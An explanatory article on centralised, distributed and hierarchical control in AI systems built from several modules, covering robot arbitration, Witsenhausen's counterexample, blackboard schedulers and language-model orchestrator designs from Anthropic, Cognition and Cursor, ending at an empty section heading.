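# Centralised, distributed and hierarchical control in AI systems built from several modules

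## Modules, controllers and coherent behaviour

Centralised, distributed and hierarchical control are three ways of organising decisions in an AI system that has several parts. A robot may run separate programs to interpret camera images, plan routes and monitor the battery. A group of language models may divide a research question among themselves. Both systems need a way to determine which part acts, on what information and how often. Researchers were already arguing over the best arrangement in the 1980s.

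A *module* is a part of an AI system with its own inputs, outputs and job. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* treats modularity as the extent to which a system can be divided into interacting parts that a person can understand separately. A route planner is easy to understand separately, because an engineer can give it a map and two addresses and check the answer without knowing anything about other parts, such as the battery.

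A *controller* is whatever decides which module acts and what it does. It is often an identifiable program, but it can also be a fixed priority rule, such as one that puts a flat battery ahead of everything else, or an auction in which modules bid for the right to act. Any such rule for choosing one action when modules propose different ones is called *arbitration*.

### Language-model agents as modules

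Many recent systems use language models as their modules. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text. It reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *language-model agent* is a language model working in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. *Tools* are functions outside the model, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The agent's *context* is the text available to the model when it chooses an action, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results.

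Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop down formally. If h(t) is the agent's history at step t, a(t) the action it takes and o(t) what the environment returns, then

h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

where ⊕ means "append". The history grows with every step, and once it exceeds the model's token limit the system cuts it. Two agents can therefore run on the very same model and still be different modules, since one has read the customer's complaint and the other has not.

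### Why divide a system at all

One reason to build a system from several modules is specialisation. Jennings, in *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a medical diagnosis that needs knowledge of heart disease, blood disorders and respiratory illness. He points out that merging this expertise into one program may be impractical for historical or political reasons as well as technical ones.

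Working in parallel helps even when each module could do the whole job alone. Several searchers usually find a lost object in a large area sooner than one does, and Jennings notes that two agents who share what they discover can sometimes finish in less than half the time one would take.

For language-model agents, the limit on context often matters more than either. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an effect called context rot, in which a model gets worse at recalling what is in its context as tokens accumulate. The guide attributes this partly to the fact that every token can attend to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and the model becomes less able to track them as n grows. A separate agent with a fresh context can get round this by reading tens of thousands of tokens on one narrow question and returning a summary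 of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. The guide dates from the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and stronger models have appeared since, but Anthropic expected the problem to affect context windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

Tasks also differ in how quickly they need a response. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) uses the example of an aircraft. Keeping it stable takes frequent corrections, so each one has to be simple to calculate. Planning a route to a distant destination takes far more calculation, but the route can change much more slowly. A single program that did both in one pass would delay each correction until it had calculated the route. Poole and Mackworth's chapter *Hierarchical Control* makes the same objection to the obvious way of building a robot, in which sensors feed one big reasoning engine that drives the motors. It calls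 this "a bad architecture for intelligent systems", because slow reasoning about goals fits badly with the quick reactions needed to dodge an obstacle.

Dividing a task among modules creates a *coordination cost*, which is the time, messages and computation they spend on working together instead of on the task. Jennings warns that distributing small tasks can take more work than doing them all in one place. Kim and colleagues argue that language-model agents also lose information, because an agent must compress what it has learnt into a message before another can use it.

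### Three questions that place a design

Designs can be classified by which modules make decisions, what information each module has, and how often each one decides. These criteria should be kept separate because a design can be centralised by one and distributed by another. For example, ten programs on one computer might read and write a single shared table of jobs while each picks its own next job. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) classes agents that share one data structure in this way as "centralized", which is reasonable with respect to information, although the decision-making is distributed.

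Under **centralised control**, one controller makes the decisions that bind all modules, whether it does the work itself or delegates to them. In the pure case, the controller also receives every module's measurements, and the whole system runs at the controller's pace.

Under **distributed control**, no module has authority over all the others. The modules divide tasks through messages, bids or shared records, and each has access only to its own measurements and whatever the others pass on. Control engineers often use the term more narrowly. In *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control*, Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter (2025) reserve "distributed" for controllers that exchange information with one another and use "decentralised" for controllers that exchange none. Usage varies, however, and IEEE's introductory page *Decentralized Control* describes decentralised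 agents that exchange limited information with their neighbours. Here "distributed" covers both, with modules that exchange nothing as the limiting case.

Under **hierarchical control**, a slower layer sets goals for a faster one, which decides how to meet them. Poole and Mackworth describe a small delivery robot with three layers. The top layer holds a list of named places to visit, and passes down the coordinates of the next one with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards those coordinates, and turns left whenever a whisker on the front of the robot touches something. The bottom layer turns the wheels and reports the robot's position. The top layer receives no information about obstacles, only whether the robot has arrived. The middle layer receives the coordinates of a storage room, for example, without any indication that the place is a storage room.

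As a working figure for its own designs, *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) says that the lower control loops should respond at least five times as fast as the upper ones, so that a lower loop can more or less settle on one target before the next arrives. A layered system is not necessarily hierarchical. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control* (2022) points to centralised traffic systems that split their calculation into layers for convenience, although no upper controller guides a lower one.

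| | Who decides | Who knows what | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One controller, for all modules | The controller has the whole picture; each module has its own part | At the controller's pace |
| Distributed | The modules, by messages, bids or shared records | Each module has its own measurements and what others pass on | Each at its own pace, or in agreed rounds |
| Hierarchical | Each layer, within the goals it gets from above | Wide and coarse at the top, narrow and detailed at the bottom | Slowly at the top, quickly at the bottom |

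Many systems fit no single row. In *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control*, Rafy, Patari and Srivastava (2026) designed controllers that switch between rows while running. They control small devices on a power grid, such as solar inverters. In the centralised mode, a supervisor uses measurements from the whole feeder (the local stretch of grid) and sends out commands. In the distributed mode, each device uses its own readings and short messages from devices that are electrically close to it. A group of devices can also form a temporary zone with a leader, which collects data from that zone and commands only the devices in it. A device can also fall back on its own readings alone.

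Under the switching rule, a device whose own readings look anomalous switches to local operation. If its neighbours' reports suggest that a disturbance is spreading, it joins a zone or turns to the supervisor, depending on how closely the devices affect one another and how much capacity they have left. The rest of the feeder can stay in its existing mode, so one grid may run under several designs at once. Rafy and colleagues tried this on a laboratory test bench rather than a live grid, which is fairly typical. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (2026) says that researchers have built and compared very few of the architectures they have theorised about.

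Language-model systems can also fall between central and distributed control. Kim and colleagues measured several points on this range, including a "hybrid" in which one agent directs the others but lets them exchange some messages directly.

### What other authors mean by "centralized" and "hierarchical"

In the most common arrangement of language-model agents, an *orchestrator* divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called *workers*, and combines their results. This arrangement also has the least settled name. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists centralised and hierarchical systems separately and puts Magentic-One, a well-known system with an orchestrator, under "centralized". *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) covers Magentic-One under the joint heading "Centralized/Hierarchical Systems" and calls its layout a "hierarchical topology". The two papers also classify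 MetaGPT, a framework for agents that write software, differently. *InconLens* groups it with systems that have a shared pool of messages, while *Recognize Your Orchestrator* groups it with systems that have a manager.

The usage can shift within a single paper. Kim and colleagues call their orchestrator design "centralized" and then label its policy "hierarchical". *MALBO* (2025) uses both words in one sentence about a research system with a lead agent. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) treats hierarchical delegation as a looser alternative to central orchestration, which is nearly the opposite of what the others mean. Readers who compare results across these papers by label alone will therefore draw the wrong conclusions.

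Here an orchestrator with workers counts as centralised, because one agent makes the decisions the others must follow. A system counts as hierarchical only if its layers have their own authority and run at their own speeds. The line is not perfectly sharp, because a worker chooses its own searches while carrying out an assignment, and one that did so for hours without reporting back would start to look like a lower layer. But in the usual design, a worker acts only when the orchestrator calls on it and has no ongoing responsibility after it returns its result.

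### Coherent behaviour

Each of these designs is meant to produce *coherent behaviour* in the whole system. The term covers three requirements, and a system can meet one while failing another.

The first requirement is that actions do not undo one another. An office with a heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 20 fails this requirement, because both machines run all day and the air conditioner removes the heat that the heater adds. Jennings lists this failure among the dangers of distributed control, where agents "may unwittingly undo the results of each others activities".

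A coherent system also serves one consistent set of goals. Suppose a shop's sales staff promise next-day delivery to win customers, while its warehouse holds parcels until a van is full to save fuel. Each department does its job well and neither undoes the other's work, but no single ranking of speed against cost would justify both policies.

The remaining requirement is stability, which means that the system returns to normal after a disturbance instead of swinging further away. Two showers sharing a small boiler can lose this stability. When someone runs a kitchen tap, the first shower goes cold, so the bather turns up the hot water. That takes heat from the second shower, whose bather does the same, and soon both showers are swinging between scalding and freezing. *Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes a similar risk in industrial plants where each unit's controller ignores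 its effects on the other units. If those effects are strong, the plant may perform poorly and even become unstable.

The office with the two machines can meet one demand while failing another. Its temperature may be steady, so it is stable in the third sense, but it wastes electricity and so fails in the first.

Coherence is also different from coordination, the process of taking others into account when choosing what to do. Jennings describes a robot that sees a second robot heading for exit 2 and therefore chooses exit 1. The second robot is only going that way to pick something up and also intends to leave by exit 1, so they get in each other's way even though the first robot tried to coordinate. Behaviour can also look coherent without any coordination. When it starts to rain in a park and everyone runs to the only tree, an onlooker might think the movement was choreographed, but nobody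 planned it. Good behaviour in a few trials is therefore weak evidence that the modules are working together properly.

### The delivery robot

A hypothetical hospital robot that carries medicines and samples between wards illustrates the comparison. It has four modules. The perception module turns camera and laser readings into a picture of what is nearby. The route planning module finds paths on a map of the building. The battery module tracks the remaining charge and the position of the charger. The deliveries module keeps the list of jobs and their deadlines.

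The robot is taking urgent medicine to a ward at the far end of the building when its perception module detects parked beds blocking the corridor. The module can't predict whether they will be there for two minutes or an hour. The route planner finds a detour through another wing that is about twice as long. The battery is low, with enough charge to take the detour or return to the charger, but probably not to do both.

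The battery module recommends turning back, the deliveries module pressing on, and the route-planning module using the other wing. Each recommendation is reasonable, though waiting a minute or two might be best. None of the four modules has all the facts. The battery module has no record of how urgent the medicine is, and the deliveries module has no reading of the charge. The robot can make only one move at a time, and if control alternates between these two modules, it will shuttle back and forth in front of the beds until the charge runs out. If a nurse steps out from behind one of the beds, the robot has a fraction of a second to brake, even if the conflict between the modules is unresolved.

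## The case for a single controller

The hospital robot's modules disagree because each has only some of the facts. The most direct remedy is to send every fact to one controller and let it decide for all the modules. Under ideal conditions, no other arrangement can do better.

### The imitation argument

Suppose a system has m modules, and module i chooses its action by applying a rule δᵢ to its own observations oᵢ. Together the rules δ₁ to δₘ form a divided policy. Now give one controller all the observations and a copy of every rule. It can work out what each module would have done and order exactly that, so it can match any divided policy, including the best one. It can also follow policies that no divided system could, such as making the first module's action depend on what the second has observed. Adding options to a set can't make the best option in it worse, so

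V(best central policy) ≥ V(best divided policy)

where V is the expected reward. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, rely on the same equivalence in a proof. They treat a team of agents with fixed rules as one agent whose observation at each step is the list of everybody's observations.

Separate modules can make decisions as well as a single controller. Suppose the robot should take the detour only if the medicine is urgent and the charge is sufficient. The deliveries module and the battery module could each have a veto, with the robot setting off only if neither uses it. This always gives the right answer, so a controller with both facts couldn't improve on it. A single controller has an advantage when the right action for one module depends on details that only another module has.

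The argument assumes that observations reach the controller, and orders return, instantly and without using any resources. Real messages take time, and Bernstein and colleagues mention two robots pushing a box together, which could spend that time pushing. The argument also assumes unlimited computation. It guarantees that some central policy is at least as good as any divided one, but a real controller with limited computation may never find that policy, and may do worse than simple modules with decent rules.

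### What divided information costs

A linear-quadratic-Gaussian control problem shows how large the gap can be. In this class of problems, twice the push has twice the effect, the penalty for an error grows with its square, and random disturbances follow a bell curve. When one controller with a perfect memory makes all the decisions, the best rule is linear, meaning the action is a fixed multiple of the estimated error. In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, Witsenhausen (1968) used this problem to disprove some researchers' conjecture that linear rules would also be best for several controllers.

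His example has two controllers that try to bring a number to zero. The number x₀ starts at random, following a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5. The first controller observes x₀ exactly and can shift it by u₁, but each shift costs k²u₁², with k = 0.2 in the usual version. The second controller can shift the result for free, but it has only a noisy reading y, with a typical error of 1. In symbols,

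x₁ = x₀ + u₁, y = x₁ + noise, x₂ = x₁ − u₂

and the aim is to minimise the average of k²u₁² + x₂².

A single controller with both readings would achieve zero cost. It would leave the number unchanged at the first step, remember x₀, and subtract exactly x₀ at the second step, when shifts add nothing to the cost. Any cost above zero therefore results from dividing the information.

The best pair of linear rules costs about 0.96, which is hardly better than leaving all the work to the second controller. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller shifts every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5, and its noisy reading is almost always good enough for that. The cost drops to 0.404, nearly all of it from the first controller's shifts.

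The first controller's action also serves as a message, which Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust (2024), in *Joint Communication and Control*, call the "dual role of control". Researchers have improved the message by using more values. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2016), in *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems*, found a rule with five slightly sloping steps on each side of zero and a cost of 0.167.

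Separate controllers may not find such a rule by improving one at a time. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, distinguish a global optimum from a "person-by-person" optimum, in which no controller can gain by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. The best pair of linear rules is a person-by-person optimum, because the best response to a linear rule is also linear. But the controllers could cut the cost by more than four-fifths by changing their rules together.

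An obvious objection is that real controllers can usually send each other messages. Mehmetoglu and colleagues tested a version in which the first controller also sends a noisy signal to the second. As they allowed the signal more power, the lowest cost they found fell from 0.167 to 0.012, though the lower figure doesn't account for the power used. Grover and Sahai (2010) argue in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that the central difficulty remains with such a channel. They also show that in variants with other kinds of noise, stepped rules can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

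Linear rules are still best in some versions of the problem, and in an October 2026 preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li claim to have found exactly which ones. If the starting number's standard deviation is at most half that of the noise, linear rules are always best. If it is larger, they are best only when the first controller's shifts are penalised heavily enough. For a standard deviation of 5, the formula puts the threshold at roughly k = 1.98, far above Witsenhausen's 0.2. The proof is too new to have had much independent checking, but Lu and Li's own search of 192 settings found 39 where a nonlinear rule won, all on the predicted side. Even where linear rules are best, two separate controllers incur some penalty that a single controller with both readings would avoid entirely.

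### How hard it is to find the best policy

Witsenhausen's problem has only two decisions. Bernstein and colleagues studied how the difficulty grows in problems with many steps. They started from a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a decision-maker moves between states. Each action has a known probability of leading to each next state and earns a known expected reward. They asked whether any policy can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps.

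| Who decides | What they observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | The full state | P-complete |
| One decision-maker | Partial information about the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more decision-makers | Separate, partial information | NEXP-complete |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had earlier established the results for one decision-maker. A computer can solve a P-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but exact methods for the one here take exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm can always solve a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time. Even for a problem of size 5, exponential growth gives 2⁵, or 32, while doubly exponential growth gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

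The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square grid, with rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. Two agents each learn the position of one square, one binary digit at a time. Each then names a tile for its own square, and both lose a point if the two tiles couldn't belong to one correct tiling. If the squares are neighbours, for example, the rules must allow those tiles to sit side by side. Since neither agent learns which square the other has, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same correct tiling of the entire grid. Learning the positions takes only 80 steps for a grid with a million squares on each side, so a short problem can contain a very large puzzle.

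A controller that received both positions would have a much easier task. It would only need to find two tiles that fit those two squares, and it could choose different tiles next time.

Bernstein and colleagues also considered teams whose observations would reveal the full state if combined. With three or more agents, the problem is still NEXP-complete. If the agents could pool their observations at every step, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process, the easiest case in the table.

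These results are about finding the exact best policy in the worst case. A team may quickly find a policy that is good enough, and many practical problems have a structure that makes them easier. The results also concern choosing the agents' rules beforehand. Having a single planner choose all the rules doesn't remove the difficulty if the agents must later act on separate information.

### A shared blackboard and one scheduler

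A central controller can leave the specialist work to other modules. In a *blackboard system*, these modules communicate by reading from and writing to a shared memory, the blackboard, and a scheduler decides which of them contributes next. An early example is Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s to understand spoken questions.

Suppose someone asks the system, "Which papers cite Newell?" A simplified run would go like this:

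1. A module that analyses sound writes down the speech sounds it may have detected, with their start and end times.
2. Each module has a condition that describes the entries it can use. The new entries meet the word module's condition, so the system adds a job for that module to a waiting list.
3. The scheduler scores the waiting jobs. A job scores well if it builds on reliable entries and is likely to bring the system closer to a full interpretation. The scheduler runs the job with the highest score.
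4. The word module writes several candidates for the same stretch of sound, such as "cite" and "sight", with a confidence score for each.
5. These entries trigger new jobs. A grammar module can favour "cite" because it fits after "papers", and predict that a name comes next. The word module can then check the following sounds against known names.
6. The cycle repeats until one interpretation covers the whole question with a high enough score, or the system runs out of time or memory.

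The scheduler chooses the order of work as the system runs. If the system recognises a word in the middle of a sentence with high confidence, the scheduler can start there and work outwards. Modules need no information about each other, so an engineer can add one without rewriting the rest. Although the modules share information, control is centralised because no module can run until the scheduler selects it.

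The quality of the result depends heavily on the scheduler's scores. If the scheduler keeps choosing jobs that build on a wrong word, the system may run out of time before it develops the correct interpretation. BB1, a blackboard system from the 1980s, addressed this by using a blackboard for scheduling decisions as well. Some of its modules monitored progress, and BB1 could switch to another strategy when progress stalled.

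### The robot under a scheduler

The same design would resolve the delivery robot's dispute in the corridor. Perception writes that beds are blocking the way and that it has no estimate of when they will move. That entry triggers the route planner, which adds that the detour would use 8% of a full charge, compared with 4% for the direct route. The battery module writes that 12% remains, and that reaching the charger would use 7% from the corridor or 6% from the ward. The detour takes six minutes, and the deliveries module adds that the medicine is due in 15.

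With these entries in one place, the controller can compare complete plans. If the robot takes the detour now, the medicine arrives on time, but the remaining 4% charge won't get the robot to the charger. If it turns back, it can recharge, but the medicine may be late. Waiting uses almost no charge, and the robot can wait up to nine minutes before taking the detour and still deliver on time. If the beds move before then, it can use the direct route and reach the charger afterwards. The controller therefore keeps the robot waiting and checks the corridor again every minute. If the beds are still there after nine minutes, it sends the robot by the detour and asks a member of staff to collect it from the ward.

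No module could have produced this plan from its own information alone. The robot also stops shuttling back and forth, because a single controller keeps to one plan until the facts change. But when a nurse steps out from behind a bed, the command to brake may come too late if it has to wait while the scheduler scores other jobs.

### Cognition's argument against multiple agents

Companies that build language-model agents have made a similar case for central control. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) set out the view of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, and criticised the popular arrangement of an orchestrator with workers.

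His example is a request to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent is assigned the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands its instructions and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves wrongly. A final agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

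Giving both agents the original request would prevent some of these misunderstandings. But the bird and the background could still have clashing styles, because neither agent can see what the other is making. Yan concludes that agents should share their full histories, not just individual messages, and that "actions carry implicit decisions". For example, an agent that draws a pipe also chooses a colour scheme and a level of detail, usually without stating those choices.

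Witsenhausen's second controller has a similar problem because it must act without knowing what the first one observed. The Flappy Bird agents are worse off in one respect, because they have no agreed code for style, whereas Witsenhausen's controllers can agree beforehand on what each shift will mean.

Yan's simplest solution is one agent that does everything in sequence, so that each decision can take account of all the earlier ones. For tasks too long for one context, he suggests a second model that compresses the history into key events and decisions, though he admits that this is hard to get right. Human programmers resolve conflicts by talking to each other, but he thought that having the agents of 2025 do the same would not be much more reliable than using a single agent.

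The post draws on experience and includes no controlled comparison. It gives one example from 2024, when many models were bad at editing code. Developers often had a large model describe a change and a small model rewrite the file. The small model would misinterpret slight ambiguities in the description and make the wrong edit. By 2025, it was more common for a single model to decide on the change and make it in one action.

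### What changed by 2026

Ten months later, Cognition had several multi-agent systems in use. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still rejects groups of agents that all write code in parallel, but accepts designs in which "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes the changes while others search, review or give advice.

Yan gives several reasons for the change. Models had become better at using tools, recognising the limits of their own context and summarising their work for others. Agent use among Cognition's largest business customers had also grown about eightfold in six months, and people were struggling to plan and review all the work. Some had already written scripts that let one Devin manage others. The rising price of the strongest models gave Cognition another reason to combine them with cheaper ones.

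Cognition's most surprising result came from having one agent write code and another review it. The reviewer found an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of these were severe, such as logic errors and security holes. It worked best when it started without any of the coding agent's context. Yan suggests that it had to work out what the program did from the code alone, so it checked assumptions that the coding agent had left untested. It also avoided the context rot that sets in over hours of work. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and the post doesn't give the rate of false alarms.

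This finding qualifies the 2025 advice to share everything. The reviewer works better with less context, but the writer needs all of it to decide which of the reviewer's criticisms to act on. Without it, the writer might change something the user asked for or keep revising endlessly.

A second design, the "smart friend", lets a cheap model consult a stronger one when it gets stuck. Cognition tried this with its own fast model, SWE-1.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pairing closed only a small part of the quality gap between them, because SWE-1.5 often failed to recognise when it needed help or what to ask. The newer SWE-1.6 did better, though still not as well as Cognition wanted. Pairing strong Claude and GPT models worked well on the hardest problems. Stronger models than Sonnet 4.5 and SWE-1.5 have since appeared, so the early result is weak evidence of how well a current pair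 could work.

Devin can also manage a large project by assigning parts of it to other Devins, much like the orchestrators in the next section. This fits awkwardly with Yan's single-writer rule, since the assigned agents do the work themselves. He reports that managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't studied, and that agents wrongly assumed other agents had the same information they did. Cognition was still working on both problems. The 2026 post therefore allows more than one worker, but it still supports a single controller, because one agent makes the final decisions in all of these designs.

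### Limits of the case

A controller that chooses for every module has to consider combinations of actions. Ten modules with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. If checking one combination takes a millisecond, checking them all takes more than two and a half hours for a single step. An eleventh module would multiply the time by five. Ten modules that choose separately have only 50 options to check in total.

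The comparison somewhat overstates the central controller's disadvantage. If the modules don't affect one another, it can also choose for each one separately, checking 50 options. If they interact only in pairs, it checks 25 combinations for each of the five pairs, or 125 in total. It has to consider the full number of combinations when every module's best action depends on all the others, but then separate modules would finish sooner mainly because they ignore those interactions. For a robot that has to move now, a quick, passable answer may still be more useful than a perfect one hours later.

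The controller can also become a bottleneck. If ten modules each send ten reports a second, the controller has ten milliseconds to deal with each report. If it needs twenty, then after one minute it has a backlog of 3,000 reports and is acting on information that is 30 seconds old. It could skip some reports, but then it would no longer have all the facts, which was the reason for using a single controller. Delays like this helped turn robot builders against planning everything centrally.

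Context length also limits a language-model controller. If ten agents each read 50,000 tokens of material, the controller would have to read 500,000 to see everything. Summaries would fit, but they may leave out an important detail.

Even when everything fits, more information may not help, because current language models can't reliably ignore what they don't need. Cognition's code reviewer, for example, found more problems when it had less to read. In the imitation argument, extra information is harmless because the controller is ideal and can ignore it. A controller built from a current language model may make better decisions if other agents read most of the material and pass on only part of it.

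## One coordinator directing many workers

An orchestrator bases its decisions on its workers' reports, so it lacks the complete view that makes central control attractive in theory. Relying on reports lets it direct far more work than its own context could hold, but only if its instructions tell the workers what they need to know and their reports include what it needs to make decisions.

### The orchestrator's loop

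Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that answers research questions. One example asks for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A simplified run would go like this:

1. The orchestrator divides the question into parts, such as ten companies for each worker. It saves this plan outside its context, because the system cuts any context that passes 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost.
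2. It writes a brief for each worker. A good brief gives the objective, the format of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the job.
3. The workers run in parallel, each with its own context. Each one searches, judges the results and searches again until it has what the brief asks for.
4. The workers return their findings, and the orchestrator checks them for gaps, such as a company with no names.
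5. If there are gaps, the orchestrator writes new briefs or changes its plan. Otherwise it stops the search.
6. It combines the findings into one answer. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent then matches each claim to a source and adds the citations.

A single agent failed on this question because it searched slowly, one step after another.

### What briefs and reports leave out

Suppose a lawyer using the system says at the start that she is checking for conflicts of interest. The orchestrator has that message in its context, but a worker told to list the current board members of ten companies does not. If the worker finds that a director resigned last month, it will leave him off the list, although the lawyer would want his name.

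Information is also lost when the worker reports back. The worker may read hundreds of pages and return ten lists of names. If one page mentioned that two of the companies were about to merge, the worker has no reason to include it, and the orchestrator can't ask about a merger that no report mentions.

These losses may be worth accepting if the workers leave out the right things, but each worker has to decide what to leave out without seeing the whole task.

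One remedy, which Anthropic recommends, is for workers to save long outputs, such as code or reports, to files and send the orchestrator only a reference. This keeps details from changing each time an agent retells them. The orchestrator still has to judge from a short note whether a file is worth opening.

The same difficulty arises when an agent passes a long job to a fresh copy of itself. In its work on long-running applications, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed these fresh starts, because summarising the old context in place wasn't enough. But a fresh start works only if the handover note contains everything the next agent needs to continue.

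Very short reports can be enough when designers know in advance every kind of conflict that may occur, which is possible for few research questions. In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated robot arms that share a workspace. Each arm's language model chooses an action and reports it in a fixed format, along with any constraint, such as needing a slot to itself. A coordinator with fixed rules then stops any arm whose action would cause a clash. The rules cover three kinds of conflict: two arms needing the same thing, two arms needing to act together, and one arm needing another to finish first. On a task of sorting objects in a confined space, these teams succeeded about as often as teams that negotiated in ordinary language, with less than a seventieth of the communication.

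### Anthropic's research system

The system Anthropic described in June 2025 used Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 for the workers. Anthropic reported that it outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the gain may be different today.

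Anthropic also found that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, while a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. It is therefore unclear from the 90.2% figure alone whether dividing the work helped or whether one agent would have done as well with the same number of tokens.

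The speed gain is easier to attribute to the design. Running three to five workers at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

Early versions wasted much of this effort. Some created 50 workers for a simple question, kept searching for sources that didn't exist, or let agents distract each other with constant updates. In one case, the orchestrator gave a brief like "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

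In 2025, Anthropic thought most programming was a poor fit for this design because fewer parts of it can proceed independently. In 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, published three accounts of trying the design with hundreds of agents.

### Cursor's coding swarms

Cursor's first large project was a web browser written from scratch. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an initial design with no orchestrator. The agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

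Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if someone else had altered the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a complete feature.

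The faulty locking is a fairly weak argument against distributed control, since an ordinary program could have handed out the tasks. The agents' avoidance of hard work is a stronger argument, because it continued without locks. Even so, Cursor tested only one way for equals to share work, and Lin doesn't describe trying a system in which agents bid for tasks. Cursor was using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 around that time, and stronger models have appeared since.

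Cursor therefore separated planning from execution. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design the company reached after several attempts. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It creates tasks and can give part of the project to a subplanner, which may divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested the task. The report covers the finished work and any concerns, unexpected findings or departures from the plan, so important information is less likely to be left out.

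This resembles hierarchical control more than Anthropic's system does, because each subplanner has full authority over its part. But the layers don't have to run at different speeds, and the root planner remains responsible for everything.

The agents worked on the browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers answered "mostly yes" to whether agents could keep a project like this moving for days. By July, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* described the browser as a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

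That third account compares the old swarm with an improved one. Both had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. Cursor graded the results on a set of database queries with known answers, and never told the agents about these tests. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%.

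The clearest difference was in how often agents got in each other's way. These are Cursor's figures for the runs in which xAI's Grok 4.5 was both planner and worker:

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Time measured | About two hours, then paused | Four hours |
| Conflicting changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

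Some of the old swarm's trouble came from dividing the planning as well as the work. Two planners with no information about each other could design the same component differently, and the old run ended up with three separate SQL packages. The new swarm requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two parts of the project settle the same question. Agents also record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision must link to its document. If two planners contradict each other, another agent merges the documents, and the correction reaches the affected code through the links.

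The planners' instructions also allowed Cursor to use cheaper workers. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the project cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as the worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Planning with Claude Fable 5 cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens and the whole run cost more.

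Lin suspects that the benefit comes mainly from keeping each agent's context small, and secondarily from working in parallel. A planner's context doesn't fill up with code, and a worker can use its whole context for one task. The experiment can't confirm this, because Cursor changed many things at once, including its review process and the software that stores the code. Cursor also seems to have run each configuration only once. Yan and colleagues point out that the same agents can succeed in one run and fail in another on identical inputs, so small differences between the scores mean little, although chance is a less likely explanation for the very large drop in conflicts.

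### Common failures and their remedies

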